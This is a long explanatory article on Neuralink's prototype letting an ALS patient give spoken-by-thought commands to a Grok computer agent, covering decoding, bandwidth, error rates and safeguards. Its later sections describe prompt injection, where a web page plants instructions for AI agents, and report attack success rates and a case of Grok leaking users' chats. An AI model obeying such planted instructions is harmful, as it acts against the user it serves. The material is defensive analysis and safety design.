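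The simplest reading of what Neuralink has made public is that Grok received plain text. According to Antipov, the program turns brain signals into a command and passes the request to the agent. 凤凰网 similarly describes the BCI turning what Shock wants to express into usable input, which the agent then acts on. Neither says outright that the input is text, but Antipov does say that on phone calls the software first produces text and then converts it into speech. An agent built on a language model already accepts typed instructions, so connecting the two could take a few lines of code, which suits a team that was building seven other features in the same three days. The team may have added alternatives or confidence scores to the text, but it is very unlikely that Grok received neural data.

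It is less clear where the handoff takes place. Bloom runs on a phone, and 凤凰网 reports that Neuralink built it to fit the whole speech-decoding system on one. The agent works on a computer, so either the phone sends the decoded task to the computer, directly or through a server, or the computer runs its own decoder. This affects whether the wake phrase works when the phone is off or has no connection, but not what Grok can do with the words.

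### Did Neuralink connect Grok to the brain?

Several news outlets described the prototype as a direct link between a brain and an AI model. 凤凰网 wrote that Musk had plugged Grok straight into the human brain. The headline of Euronews' *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026) says that Neuralink connected the human brain to Grok, and that of Yeni Akit's *Yapmadıkları bir bu kalmıştı! İnsan beyni yapay zekaya bağlandı* (2026) says that the human brain was connected to AI. Гоменюк's headline more modestly says that the chatbot was built into Neuralink's interface.

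One way to test these claims is to imagine a keyboard in place of the implant. If the handoff is plain text, Cheryl could type "open YouTube" and Grok would receive the same characters and do the same things. Grok would then have no more access to Shock's brain than to a typist's fingers. The implant is connected to his brain, and a decoder sits between the implant and Grok.

None of the accounts describes the implant stimulating Shock's brain or Grok sending anything to it. Shock learns what the agent has done by looking at the screen.

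The articles are mostly more careful than their headlines. Yeni Akit's summary accurately says that a participant gave Grok commands by imagining speech. Euronews's summary says the company enables disabled people to control the assistant by thought, which is fair if "thought" means deliberately imagined words. 凤凰网 opens with the claim about plugging Grok into the brain, but then correctly explains the chain from BCI to agent.

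Neuralink's description can also be misunderstood. According to Губайловский, the company calls the prototype an early demonstration of how BCIs will let people work with AI directly. Shock works with Grok without using his hands or voice, which is a real change for someone who can't rely on either. But his words still pass through a decoder whose language model helps choose them, so what Grok receives is partly the software's prediction. The press claims would be closer to the truth if Grok received neural data and inferred his meaning from it.

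### The Grok agent

Grok is a family of AI models from xAI, which Musk founded in 2023. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, which may explain why the accounts disagree about who owns Grok. WATTBA names xAI, while 凤凰网 names "SpaceXSI", which looks like a misprint for some combination of SpaceX and xAI.

Neuralink is separate from the company that makes Grok, but Musk's role in both probably influenced the choice of agent. A plain-text instruction would work with any capable agent, so the engineers could have used a competitor's agent without changing the decoder. None of the accounts mentions a comparison with other agents or indicates whether xAI staff helped.

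The accounts don't specify the version of Grok either, or what "Grok agent" means. It could be a finished product that anyone can install, or a program that Neuralink's engineers wrote around one of the Grok models. Much of an agent's behaviour depends on the program around the model, which determines what the model can see and which actions it can take. Brad Smith's use of Grok in 2025 offers little guidance, since Grok only drafted text for him and he did the clicking himself.

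One outside project shows how a developer can put Grok in charge of a desktop. Farinax, in *Grok Voice from xAI controlling my macOS desktop!*, describes a home-made Mac app with more than 400 tools that let Grok's voice model control music, the web browser and system settings. A tool here is a small piece of code that does one job, such as pausing a song. The program gives the model a list of the tools and what each one does. The model replies with the name of a tool and any details it needs, and the program runs it. For Shock's command, the reply might be

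open_page(site = "YouTube")

Farinax reports very fast responses and is still testing the app. The post is short, and its set-up differs from Neuralink's. But if a developer can build something like this independently, a team of engineers could plausibly have connected Grok to Shock's computer during a three-day visit.

An agent that works from screenshots might need five rounds of looking and clicking to open YouTube, but only one round with a suitable tool. Assuming three seconds a round for illustration, that is 15 seconds instead of three. But tools can only do jobs that a developer has thought of.

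凤凰网 describes Grok taking over the screen automatically. This description doesn't settle which design Neuralink used, because an agent that visibly moves the pointer and clicks would look much the same in a short clip as a tool that opens a browser window.

The design also determines which permissions the agent needs. The accounts don't say what kind of computer Shock has, but Apple's macOS is a useful example because it asks for each of these separately:

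| What the agent does | What the user has to allow on a Mac |
|---|---|
| Takes screenshots | Screen recording |
| Clicks and types in any program | Accessibility control |
| Sends commands to a particular program | Automation, program by program |
| Works only on web pages | Access to pages, granted in the browser |

Apple created the accessibility permission largely for software that helps disabled people use a computer, so it suits Shock's case well. But a program that has it can press nearly any button on the screen, and it normally keeps the permission after the task that needed it. An agent given the permission so that it can click on YouTube can therefore also click in Shock's email. It doesn't need his passwords for websites where he is already signed in.

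An agent confined to the browser could have reached YouTube with much less access. Neuralink's agent may have been limited this way, since the one reported action took place on a website.

If Neuralink's agent uses screenshots, each one probably goes to a server, because models as large as Grok normally run in data centres rather than on a laptop. A screenshot would include any open messages or medical letters, so it could easily reveal more about Shock to the company running Grok than a two-word command does, though public discussion of the prototype has centred on access to his thoughts.

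### What the video shows

The demonstration seems to show the agent only briefly. 凤凰网 describes Grok taking over the screen and going to YouTube. The other accounts say only that the agent carries out tasks on the computer by itself. Гоменюк adds that Neuralink successfully tested the prototype on a patient with the implant, but does not say what counted as success.

Only 凤凰网 mentions YouTube, so the detail depends on that account's reliability. Its tone is promotional, and it says Shock was diagnosed with ALS seven years ago, whereas Basenor gives the year as 2024. But the YouTube detail is probably right, because a reporter watching a video is less likely to misidentify the website shown than to get a patient's medical history wrong.

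Opening YouTube is an easy task for an agent. Voice assistants have opened websites on request for years, using fixed commands and no planning. As described, the demonstration shows that Neuralink connected an imagined phrase to an action on a computer, but not that Grok can handle a task with several steps. A harder test would be to ask Grok to find an email from a clinic, add the appointment to a calendar and tell Cheryl the time. Grok would have to work across several programs and detect if the email gave two possible dates.

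The accounts also leave out most of what a viewer would need to judge how well the system works:

- the exact words Shock imagined, and the text the decoder produced
- whether Grok did anything after it reached YouTube, such as search for a video
- how long the command took, and whether the video cuts out any of the waiting
- how many attempts came before the one in the video
- whether an engineer started the decoder or helped the agent along

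The number of attempts matters most. If a command works with probability p and the team films n independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one success on film is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A system that works only one time in five would give the team at least one successful take in ten attempts 89 percent of the time. Nothing suggests that Neuralink needed ten attempts, and the system may have worked first time, but one success would look equally convincing whether it took one attempt or ten. WATTBA points out that the company has given no figures for how often the new features recognise the intended words or how fast they work. The 5.8 percent error rate that Neuralink published the day before doesn't fill this gap because, according to IT之家, the company did not explain what kind of task the participant was doing.

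Antipov says the company regards this way of using Grok as an experimental prototype, and 凤凰网 reports that Neuralink calls it an early exploration. Those descriptions fit the evidence better than many of the headlines. A working chain from imagined words to an agent in a participant's home is an achievement even if it often fails, because engineers can now measure where it fails and improve each part.

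Coverage in the following days added little about the agent. Губайловский's article of 5 November describes the same prototype and reports no new version or test results. None of the accounts gives a date for offering the agent to other participants or specifies whether Shock could still use it after the engineers left.

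## Giving a task compared with steering the cursor

How much an agent helps depends on how long the task is and how much the user cares about the details. The October demonstration is a poor guide to this because a practised cursor user could open YouTube in two or three clicks.

| | Steering the cursor | Giving a task to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the brain signal specifies | A movement or a click | Words that describe a goal |
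| Who chooses the steps | The user | The agent |
| How often the user gets feedback | Many times a second | When the decoded words appear, if the software shows them, and after each of the agent's actions |
| How the user corrects a mistake | Steers back or clicks again | Rewords the task, or stops the agent and takes over |
| What the user must attend to | The cursor, all the way to each target | The wording, then the result |
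| Brain area | Usually the hand area of the motor cortex | The speech area of the motor cortex |
| Training | Following targets on a screen | Attempting or imagining sentences |

Decoded speech alone doesn't free the user from choosing the steps. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, published in 2023, describes a man with ALS who operated computer applications with six spoken commands, which a decoder picked up from electrodes on the surface of his brain. The decoder's median accuracy was 90.59 percent over three months without retraining. But a choice among six commands conveys at most 2.6 bits, so a user has to build any larger task out of small steps. At that accuracy, the decoder would get five commands in a row right only about 61 percent of the time. A cursor user can skip the steps without decoded speech by typing the whole task for an agent, so speech mainly makes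 it quicker to instruct the agent.

Feedback is much faster with a cursor. Casey Harrell's decoder in the Davis trial produced a new velocity every hundredth of a second, according to Card and colleagues, so he could correct an error while it was still small. With an agent that takes three seconds per action, the user sees each action only after it has happened.

Wording is easier to fix, provided the software shows the text before the agent acts on it. Harrell corrected 23,566 of his decoded sentences. They averaged between ten and eleven words, and he changed about one word in eight. A ten-word command with an error would therefore usually need only one new word.

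Steering also takes less thought than a list of its steps suggests. At first Harrell tried to move his right hand as if it held a mouse, and squeezed his fist to click. Later he told the researchers that he had stopped thinking about the movement and relied on "intuition". He still had to watch the cursor, as mouse users do.

Speech has an advantage in daily calibration. With his newest cursor decoder, Harrell gained control in less than a minute each day, but spent about nine minutes in all on cursor calibration. His speech decoder kept adjusting in the background while he talked. The cursor decoder needed data on where he was aiming to do the same. The agent needs no extra calibration if it receives only text.

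### Playing a video both ways

The command "Hey Neuralink, find and play a video about pruning roses" has ten words, which take eight seconds at the 75 words a minute that one VOICE participant reached. The agent then opens the browser, goes to YouTube, clicks the search box, types the search, presses Enter and clicks a result.

A cursor user needs five selections for the same job: the browser, a YouTube bookmark, the search box, the search button and the video. They also have to type "pruning roses", which takes three seconds at the 40 words a minute that some Neuralink participants reached with imagined finger movements.

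| | Cursor | Agent that clicks through the screen | Agent with a search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selections | 13 s | none | none |
| Typing or speaking | 3 s | 8 s | 8 s |
| End of speech and final decoding | none | 3 s | 3 s |
| Loading pages | 6 s | counted in the agent's actions | counted in the agent's actions |
| Agent's actions | none | 18 s | 6 s |
| Total | 22 s | 29 s | 17 s |

The 13 seconds are based on Harrell's measured rate of 2.9 bits per second on a grid of 196 squares, which works out to 2.6 seconds a selection. The pause after speech combines an assumed second of silence with the typical time his decoder took to finalize its wording. The three seconds for each of the agent's actions and two for each page are also assumptions. The cursor column leaves out time spent choosing among the results.

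The speeds also come from different people in different trials, and Neuralink has not published all the speeds for any one person. Its figure of 75 words a minute may come from attempted speech, whereas Shock imagines his commands.

Other equally reasonable inputs change which route is faster. If Neuralink's record cursor score of 11.32 bits per second came from a grid of 900 squares, each selection took 0.87 seconds, and the cursor route would take 13 seconds. But typing could be slower. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a trial in which the faster participant reached 22 words a minute, which would add about two seconds. Brad Smith, who picks out letters with his cursor, took 77 seconds to write a 16-word reply to a reporter, according to The Verge's *Did Neuralink make the wrong bet?* (2026). At his pace, the two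 search words would take almost ten seconds, and the cursor route would take as long as the agent that clicks through the screen.

For a task this short, then, an agent may save a few seconds or lose a few.

Now suppose the task is longer, such as making a playlist of twenty short videos about pruning roses. By cursor, each video might take three selections to add and five seconds to judge from its title. Including the initial search, the job would take about four and a half minutes. Giving the command "Hey Neuralink, make a playlist of twenty short videos about pruning roses" takes under ten seconds. But an agent that clicks through the same menus at three seconds an action would still need about three and a half minutes altogether, so the wait is not much shorter. With a tool that adds a video in one action, the agent would need about 75 seconds.

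The user's own effort falls from four and a half minutes to ten seconds in either case. That matters a lot to people with ALS, who tire easily, and Card and colleagues list fatigue among the factors that affected Harrell's decoding accuracy. A careful user will use some of the saved time to read the titles the agent chose, but someone who only wants rose videos on in the background can skip that.

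### Does an agent multiply the implant's bandwidth?

凤凰网 argues that an agent does more than save effort, because it "amplifies" one sentence into a whole series of operations without extra electrodes. The outlet calls bandwidth the main bottleneck of BCIs, since the number of electrodes and the speed of decoding both have physical limits.

The request "Find and play a video about pruning roses" has 41 characters, so it carries about 41 bits at the common estimate of one bit per character for English. The wake phrase adds no information about the task because it is always the same. Over the eight seconds of speech, the rate is about five bits per second, less than a good Neuralink cursor user scores on a grid. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the grid score assumes every square is equally likely, while English text is partly predictable. But there is no sign here of a jump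 in bandwidth, and the request carries the same 41 bits however many actions the agent then takes.

Information theory has a rule for this, the data-processing inequality. Call what the user wants W, the decoded command C and the agent's actions A. If the agent learns about W only through the command, then

I(W; A) ≤ I(W; C)

where I measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. The agent's actions can't reflect more of what the user wants than the command contained. Clever processing can use up all the information in the command, but it can't create more.

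Grok may also be able to use the screen, earlier requests and general knowledge. If twenty videos would fit the request, choosing one of them takes 4.3 bits. A cursor user supplies those bits with the last click. An agent has to guess, and it may guess well if the user's history shows years of watching the same gardener, but that information doesn't pass through the implant. A user who cares which video plays can add the five words "from the Royal Horticultural Society", which takes four seconds.

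Most of the other clicks carry very little information. Someone who has decided to look for a video on YouTube will almost certainly click the search box, but an ordinary interface still requires a cursor user to steer there. The agent takes over these predictable steps. This is close to compression, where a short message is enough because the receiver can work out the rest.

凤凰网 is therefore right that each sentence can accomplish more, but its claim about bandwidth is wrong if the word has its usual meaning of information per second. The more an instruction leaves out, the more the result depends on the agent's guesses, as it did when Smith let Grok draft his replies.

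The rate at which the brain sends out information may limit a BCI more than its electrodes do. Kip Ludwig, who leads a neuroengineering institute at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told The Verge that evolution capped how much information flows from the brain to the body. He thinks it is a mistake to expect a BCI to decode faster than people can naturally type or move, though he estimates that bypassing the nerves and muscles could save about 200 milliseconds of reaction time. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* estimates that gaming and cursor control need roughly 10 bits per second and natural speech roughly 40. The company, which competes with Neuralink, puts the upper limit of its own implant at more than 200, so a person talking at an ordinary pace would use about a fifth of that. Ludwig's limit seems likely to hold for anyone who has to form each word or movement. An agent doesn't raise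 that limit, but it lets the user get more done within it.

### Where steering remains better

Some activities lose their point when an agent does them. In September 2025 Noland Arbaugh used his implant to play chess against Anna Cramling, a chess master, on a conference stage. The game was streamed live (Fortune, 2025). He could have put each move into words, since "knight to f3" is a complete instruction, but if he had asked an agent to win the game, the agent would have been playing instead of him. Tesla North's *Neuralink Summer 2025 Update* (2025) describes him using the implant to study languages and do maths. If an agent gave him the answers, he would not get the practice.

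Giving tasks in words is too slow for fast games. Neuralink's users have played shooting games, and ForkLog reports one playing World of Warcraft. In a shooting game, an opponent may cross the screen in a second, before the player has finished imagining "Hey Neuralink".

Drawing needs direct control because shapes are hard to describe. A designer who sees that a curve is slightly too flat can pull it upward and judge the result as it changes. Describing the change to an agent takes longer and is less precise. Spero Koulouras, a former software engineer with ALS, told The Verge that he spends much of his day writing code and doing 3D design on a computer he controls with small head movements. An agent could do a good deal of his coding but much less of his design work.

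People often start browsing without a goal they could state. A reader scrolls through the news, stops at a picture and opens an article they hadn't planned to read. An agent could scroll on request, but giving a new command for every screenful would be worse than using a cursor. The Debrief quotes an early Neuralink post saying that participants used the implant independently for an average of 6.5 hours a day. Few people could fill that much time with tasks planned in advance.

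A cursor can also keep choices more private. When a user clicks on a link about a medical condition, the website receives the click, but no AI company needs to see it. A spoken task reaches the agent as text, probably with screenshots if the agent works from the screen. Harrell's system has a privacy mode, marked by a red border, in which he can still talk and steer the cursor but the software saves no data. Press accounts of the Grok prototype don't mention a similar mode.

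Direct control is also useful for stopping the agent. "Hey Neuralink, stop" takes 2.4 seconds to imagine and, with the same wait for decoding as before, about five seconds to take effect. An agent that takes three seconds per action could take one or two more actions in that time. Steering to a stop button at Harrell's speed takes 2.6 seconds. A dedicated gesture would be even faster, because his click decoder used a 70-millisecond window to detect each click. If he could stop an agent by squeezing his fist, an occasional false click would interrupt a task but do little other harm.

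### Is speech where the field is heading?

The Verge argued in April 2026 that competitors had overtaken Neuralink by working on speech while it concentrated on cursor control. By then, Neuralink was recruiting for speech trials in Dallas and Abu Dhabi, using the same implant. The article also notes that speech and cursor BCIs both read motor signals, so the dispute is mostly about which product helps patients more.

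Matt Angle, Paradromics's chief executive, says that Neuralink did make a mistake. Being able to talk to loved ones again is the biggest improvement in quality of life he can imagine from a BCI, and he considers cursor typing too slow for it. Angle has a commercial reason to think so, because Paradromics put speech first. But Smith's 16 words in 77 seconds support him on speed, since waiting more than a minute for an answer would disrupt most conversations.

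Ian Burkhart lost his speech for two weeks after a diving accident in 2010, and during that time he wanted to communicate more than he wanted to move. He later spent about seven years in a trial of a motor BCI at Ohio State University. He can talk again but would still like a speech BCI to enter text into a computer quickly. He also thinks American health insurers may accept speech implants more easily, since they already pay for devices that speak for people.

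Sergey Stavisky, who moved from motor to speech research in 2019 and co-led the Davis trial, defends Neuralink's original choice of cursor control. When the company started in 2016, university trials had shown that cursor control worked and that better hardware could turn it into a useful medical device, while speech decoding was much less developed. Stavisky has been a paid consultant to Neuralink and has an indirect connection to Paradromics through a colleague, so his interests don't all favor Neuralink.

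Koulouras gives the strongest support for the cursor. If he had to choose, he wrote, "for me it's motor by a mile", because speech alone would not let him do everything he does on a computer. He co-founded the company that makes his head tracker, which may influence his view. But he also called family gatherings "torturous" because he can't joke with his relatives in real time, and current motor BCIs are too slow to fix that.

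His objection to speech is weaker with an agent, because the user can then control a computer through decoded words. The Verge also suggested that speech BCIs could make it easier to prompt chatbots and agents. This could make speech a better option than steering the cursor for coding or email, but it helps little with 3D design, where the difficulty is describing the design in words.

The sizes of the patient groups make it less certain that speech will replace the cursor. The Verge gives recent estimates of about 30,000 Americans with ALS and 300,000 with spinal cord injuries. Most people in the larger group can still talk, so they can give an agent a task through a microphone without brain surgery. An implant gives them the cursor as well. Arbaugh, who is in this group, used his implant for 69 hours in one week even though he had always had voice control available.

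The Verge was also wrong that speech BCIs had worked only in controlled laboratory settings, which was its reason for giving motor BCIs the advantage in home use. Harrell had already been using his speech decoder at home without researchers for well over a year, though Card and colleagues' full account of it appeared only in June. Speech decoding is now as practical as the cursor for people who can't talk, but it hasn't made the cursor unnecessary, even for Harrell.

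### Using both

*Living life through a brain-computer interface*, which Harrell wrote with Card, one of the researchers, describes his speech decoder as "only half of the puzzle". He also needed a mouse to work independently. With both, he says, he can do everything a normal computer user does, "just slower". He got the cursor almost a year after his surgery and used it for about two hours a day on average from then on.

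His system ran three decoders on signals from the same 256 electrodes, one for speech, one for cursor movement and one for clicks. The speech decoder was always on. He switched the other two on and off with his eyes, so that he could try to speak without also moving the cursor. One of the four electrode arrays carried relatively little information about speech but responded more strongly when he tried to control the cursor.

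Besides serving as a switch, eye tracking worked better than the neural cursor for some targets. On a fine grid, Harrell scored 2.90 bits per second with the neural cursor and 0.80 with his gaze. On a coarse grid with tiles more than twice as wide, he scored 1.67 with the neural cursor and 2.59 with his gaze. He mostly used his eyes for the large buttons of the BCI's own menus and the neural cursor for the small ones on his computer.

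A Neuralink user might also be able to combine speech and cursor control with one implant, if the threads in the speech area pick up enough activity related to the hand. Harrell did so with a different kind of electrode, but he is only one person. His cursor was far slower than Neuralink's best, so a user who wanted a fast cursor might need a second implant in the hand area. Neuralink has not disclosed whether Shock can steer a cursor with his implant. 凤凰网 reports that he picks replacement words on his phone keyboard by thought, which would require some way of selecting them, but it doesn't explain how he does it.

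By using both modes, the user can choose the rose video and still get to it quickly. The user imagines "Hey Neuralink, find videos about pruning roses", which takes 5.6 seconds. After the usual wait, an agent with a search tool brings up the results in three seconds, and the user clicks on one. The video's page takes two seconds to load, so the total is about 16 seconds, roughly the same as with the agent alone.

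The agent and the user could interfere with each other if both control the same pointer. The software could pause the agent whenever the user deliberately moves the cursor, ignoring movements small enough to be decoder jitter. An agent that works through tools avoids most of the problem, because it leaves the pointer to the user.

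## Misread commands, agent mistakes and safeguards

A drifting cursor does little harm until the user clicks. An agent clicks on its own, so an error anywhere between the brain and the browser can result in an unwanted email or payment. Such errors can happen in four ways.

In a false wake, the agent starts working when nobody has given it a task. For example, Shock might use his synthetic voice to tell a visitor that he only has to think "Hey Neuralink, open my email". The decoder could get every word right, and the agent would still open his inbox in front of the visitor.

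In a misdecoded task, the user gives a real command but the decoder misreads it. For example, a user might want to cancel Tuesday's dentist appointment, but the decoder produces "Thursday". The agent correctly follows the decoded command and cancels a physiotherapist's visit instead.

The agent can also make mistakes when carrying out a correctly decoded task. For example, if the user asks it to tell Anna that he can come on Saturday, it might pick the wrong Anna from his address book.

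In a prompt injection, text written by someone other than the user misleads the agent. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest kettle, and one shop's web page might contain an instruction for AI agents to ignore other shops. A language model receives the user's request and the page's text as one stream, with no firm boundary between them, so it may treat the shop's instruction as part of its task.

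The user may not be able to tell these failures apart, because he sees only that Thursday's appointment is gone. To find the cause, engineers need a record of the decoded words and of each action the agent took.

### Is one wrong word in 17 good enough?

IT之家 takes Neuralink's 5.8 percent word error rate to mean that most of the meaning survives. That is fair for conversation, where a listener can ask about a misread word, but an error is more likely to matter in a command, which is short and depends on most of its words. 江流川 is more cautious and lists misread key words among the problems that still affect safety in daily use.

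The arithmetic is the same as for the two-word wake phrase. With a word error rate of e and independent errors, a task of n words is fully correct with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

At a 5.8 percent word error rate, the chance of decoding every word correctly is about 62 percent for eight words and 30 percent for twenty, if errors are independent. The table also includes two cases with more hopeful assumptions. In one, half of the errors are harmless. The other uses 99 percent accuracy. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Casey Harrell reached that level in copy tests while using his voice.

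| Length of task | Every word right at 5.8% | No harmful error, if half are harmless | Every word right at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 words | 79% | 89% | 96% |
| 8 words | 62% | 79% | 92% |
| 20 words | 30% | 56% | 82% |

This arithmetic wrongly assumes that word errors are independent. They cluster, because a few seconds of poor signal can spoil several neighbouring words, and one wrong word can lead the language model to choose others that fit it. Clustering changes the share of perfect commands even when the word error rate stays the same. In 125 commands of eight words each, 58 wrong words give an error rate of 5.8 percent. If the errors come three to a command, about 19 commands contain errors and 85 percent are perfect, compared with 54 percent if no command contains more than one error.

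Harrell's home use offers a rough check of the formula. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, and 53.3 percent were right the first time. The formula gives 53 percent for sentences of that length at Neuralink's error rate. The match is partly luck, since his sentences varied in length and his word error rate at home is unknown. Still, a user who gives long commands should expect mistakes in many of them.

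Many of those mistakes won't matter. An agent will do the same thing whether it receives "open the YouTube" or "open YouTube". It can also use context to correct some of the harmful ones. If it receives "cancel my Thursday dentist appointment" and the calendar shows a dentist appointment on Tuesday and nothing on Thursday, it can correct the day to Tuesday.

The agent can repair only some decoding errors, because the decoder's own language model has already removed most of the ones that sounded odd. Those that reach the agent tend to make sense. "Order two boxes" and "order ten boxes" are both reasonable requests, and the screen may not show which one the user meant.

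Suppose a user gives 100 eight-word commands, and 21 contain a harmful error, as in the middle column of the table. If the agent repairs 14 of these, it carries out 93 commands as intended and acts on a wrong but plausible guess in the other seven. A user who sees 93 good results will probably check less carefully, which makes the seven errors harder to catch. An agent that asked whenever the decoder's leading candidates were close would annoy the user more often but leave fewer wrong guesses unnoticed.

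### How often agents get it right

Agents have improved quickly at operating computers. OSWorld, a widely used test, consists of 369 tasks on real desktop software, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, and is scored by whether the computer ends up in the right state. When it was introduced in 2024, people completed about 72 percent of the tasks and the best model about 12 percent. By early 2026, the leading models had reached the human level. Most of the tasks are much harder than opening YouTube, so these scores understate how often an agent would succeed at a simple command.

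Grok is among the stronger models. Version 4.6 came out eleven weeks before Neuralink's demonstration, and SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a focus on "long-running agents". Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of nine benchmarks, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the firm's separate index of tool use and multi-step tasks, it tied for first with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 59, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026).

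The benchmark charts in SpaceXAI's announcement cover coding and office work. None of those benchmarks measures whether Grok can find and press the right button on a screen, and an index score of 59 doesn't mean 59 percent of a user's commands would work. Neuralink may also have used another version of Grok, so even a good screen-control score for Grok 4.6 might not apply.

Long tasks are harder because small mistakes add up. Making a playlist of twenty videos takes about sixty selections. An agent that gets 99 percent of them right and never notices its mistakes would complete the playlist correctly 55 percent of the time. If it noticed and fixed four out of five mistakes, that would rise to 89 percent, so checking its own work matters about as much as clicking accurately.

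In the model card for Grok 4.6, which describes the model's tests and intended uses, SpaceXAI, Grok's maker, excludes autonomous high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine, law and finance without appropriate human oversight. Renewing a prescription or paying a carer is an ordinary reason for someone with ALS to use a computer. A sensible reading of the guidance is that Grok may fill in the forms for such tasks but the user should approve them.

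### Measured resistance to prompt injection

Laboratories test for prompt injection by planting instructions in the emails, web pages or files that an agent reads, then counting how often it follows them. AgentDojo, a common public test, has 97 tasks set in everyday software such as email and banking.

Grok 4.20 did worse than Grok 4.1 on two published safety tests. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives an attack success rate of 5 percent when the model reasons before answering and 1 percent when it doesn't. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, gives 33 percent. On AgentHarm, a separate test, Grok 4.20 complied with 30 percent of harmful requests, compared with 14 and 4 percent for the two modes of Grok 4.1. Both increases could come from the model becoming more willing to follow instructions of every kind, or from a change in how xAI ran the tests.

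| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | AgentDojo | 5% with reasoning, 1% without |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | AgentDojo | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Anthropic's browser test, before safeguards | about 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's test with text hidden in outside content | 3.77% |

The Claude figure comes from VentureBeat, and the GPT figure from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The table can't be used to rank the companies, because each test uses different attacks and a high figure may reflect a more demanding test. Anthropic's browser test covers 129 environments, and on other tests the company reports how the success rate rises when an attacker gets up to 100 or 200 tries. VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and that Google published no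 injection results for its Gemini 3 models. The table does show that Grok 4.20 was far from immune to prompt injection, though Grok 4.6 may do better.

Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 75 times as often as attacks sent directly in a chat, which succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time. An agent that browses the web for its user reads outside content on every page.

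How often this would affect a user depends mostly on how many hostile pages the agent visits. If it reads 100 pages a day and one page in 1,000 contains an attack, an attack would work about once a month at a success rate of 33 percent, and about once in nine months at 3.77 percent. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the real share would probably rise if agents became common enough to be worth attacking.

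Defences against prompt injection are improving, as the security specialist Bruce Schneier reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who has followed these attacks for years, describes an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that kept a secret through 6,000 attempts to extract it. The true success rate would very likely be below one in 2,000 if future attacks resembled these, but attackers learn from what failed. Willison still advises against using an agent where an injection "could cause irreversible damage". Grok's maker, xAI, has also been slow to fix at least one weakness. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported in August that researchers could still get Grok to leak users' chats two months after xAI learned of the problem.

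### Safeguards that a paralysed user can afford

An able-bodied user who sees an agent make a mistake can grab the mouse. Someone with ALS may need several seconds and real effort to intervene, so a safeguard that most people find effortless can be burdensome for them.

**Showing the decoded command** before the agent acts lets the user catch false wakes and misdecoded tasks, if they are looking at the screen. The software could display "cancel my Thursday appointment" for three seconds and go ahead unless the user objects. At 20 commands a day, this adds one minute of waiting and usually requires no extra action. It doesn't stop the agent from choosing the wrong Anna or relying on a misleading web page, because in those cases the command was decoded correctly.

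Requiring approval is safer than a countdown, and one approval per command takes only about 2.6 seconds at Harrell's cursor speed. But if the user had to approve every action, a playlist of twenty videos would need about sixty approvals, nearly as many selections as making it with the cursor.

It is more practical to **confirm only risky actions**, such as sending, buying or deleting. A simple rule shows where to draw the line. If p is the chance that an action is wrong, L the time it would take to put right and c the time it takes to confirm, asking saves time when

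p × L > c

With a 7 percent chance of error and a five-second confirmation, asking the user to confirm saves time on average if a mistake would take more than about 71 seconds to fix. Replacing a wrong video takes less time than that, but rebooking a medical appointment takes far more, especially for a user who can't phone the clinic. Such a user should see more confirmations than an able-bodied one, even though each one takes them more effort.

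The software around the model, not the model itself, should classify actions as risky, because a page that has misled the model about the task may also mislead it about the risk. The confirmation should name the actual recipient or price, such as "Send to Anna Becker?", because "Shall I continue?" wouldn't show the user that the agent had chosen the wrong Anna.

A speech decoder that has just misread a command while the signal was poor may also misread the user's "no" as "yes" at the confirmation step. Confirming with a click or a long look at a button avoids relying on the decoder twice. A tired user may also approve something that is only close to what they meant, as Brad Smith may have done with Grok's drafts, and frequent, unnecessary confirmations would make this more likely.

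**Undo** takes no effort until the user needs it. It works well for moved files and changed settings, badly for payments, and not at all for an email that someone has read. Many email programs hold a message briefly so that the sender can recall it, and Gmail's default is five seconds. For Shock, those five seconds might run out just as the system finished decoding a command to stop. A delay of one or two minutes would suit him better, and it would matter for few emails.

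**Limited permissions** are particularly useful here because they require no effort from the user during a command. The agent could work in a separate browser where Shock isn't signed in to his bank, or read his email without being able to send any. These limits apply whichever of the four failures occurs. They also block some useful tasks, and someone else will probably have to set them up. A spouse or carer who controls the settings also controls part of what the user can do alone, so the user should be able to inspect and change them.

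The last safeguard is **a stop signal that works while the agent runs**. It should bypass both the speech decoder and the agent, because either may have failed. The signal could be a fist squeeze with a low detection threshold, or closing the eyes for two seconds in front of an eye tracker. The agent should also pause if the implant's wireless link drops, because the user can no longer object.

Neuralink has not shown any of these five working with the Grok agent, as far as the press accounts reveal. 凤凰网 gives the fullest description of the demonstration and mentions no step for confirming, undoing or stopping. The engineers can build a correction screen, since they made a keyboard that offers replacement words, but that keyboard is for text Shock writes in phone apps. They may have put a stop button on the computer and left it out of the video. Shock's wife or an engineer could presumably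 have taken over the mouse, which is adequate protection for a demonstration but not for someone alone at home.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Smith said he was responsible for the posts he drafted with Grok, and he had read them first. But a user whose agent buys the wrong kettle may not have seen the order.

American contract law gives him limited help. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. A shop could therefore argue that the order binds him. He could return the kettle, but he might not be able to get his money back for a non-refundable ticket.

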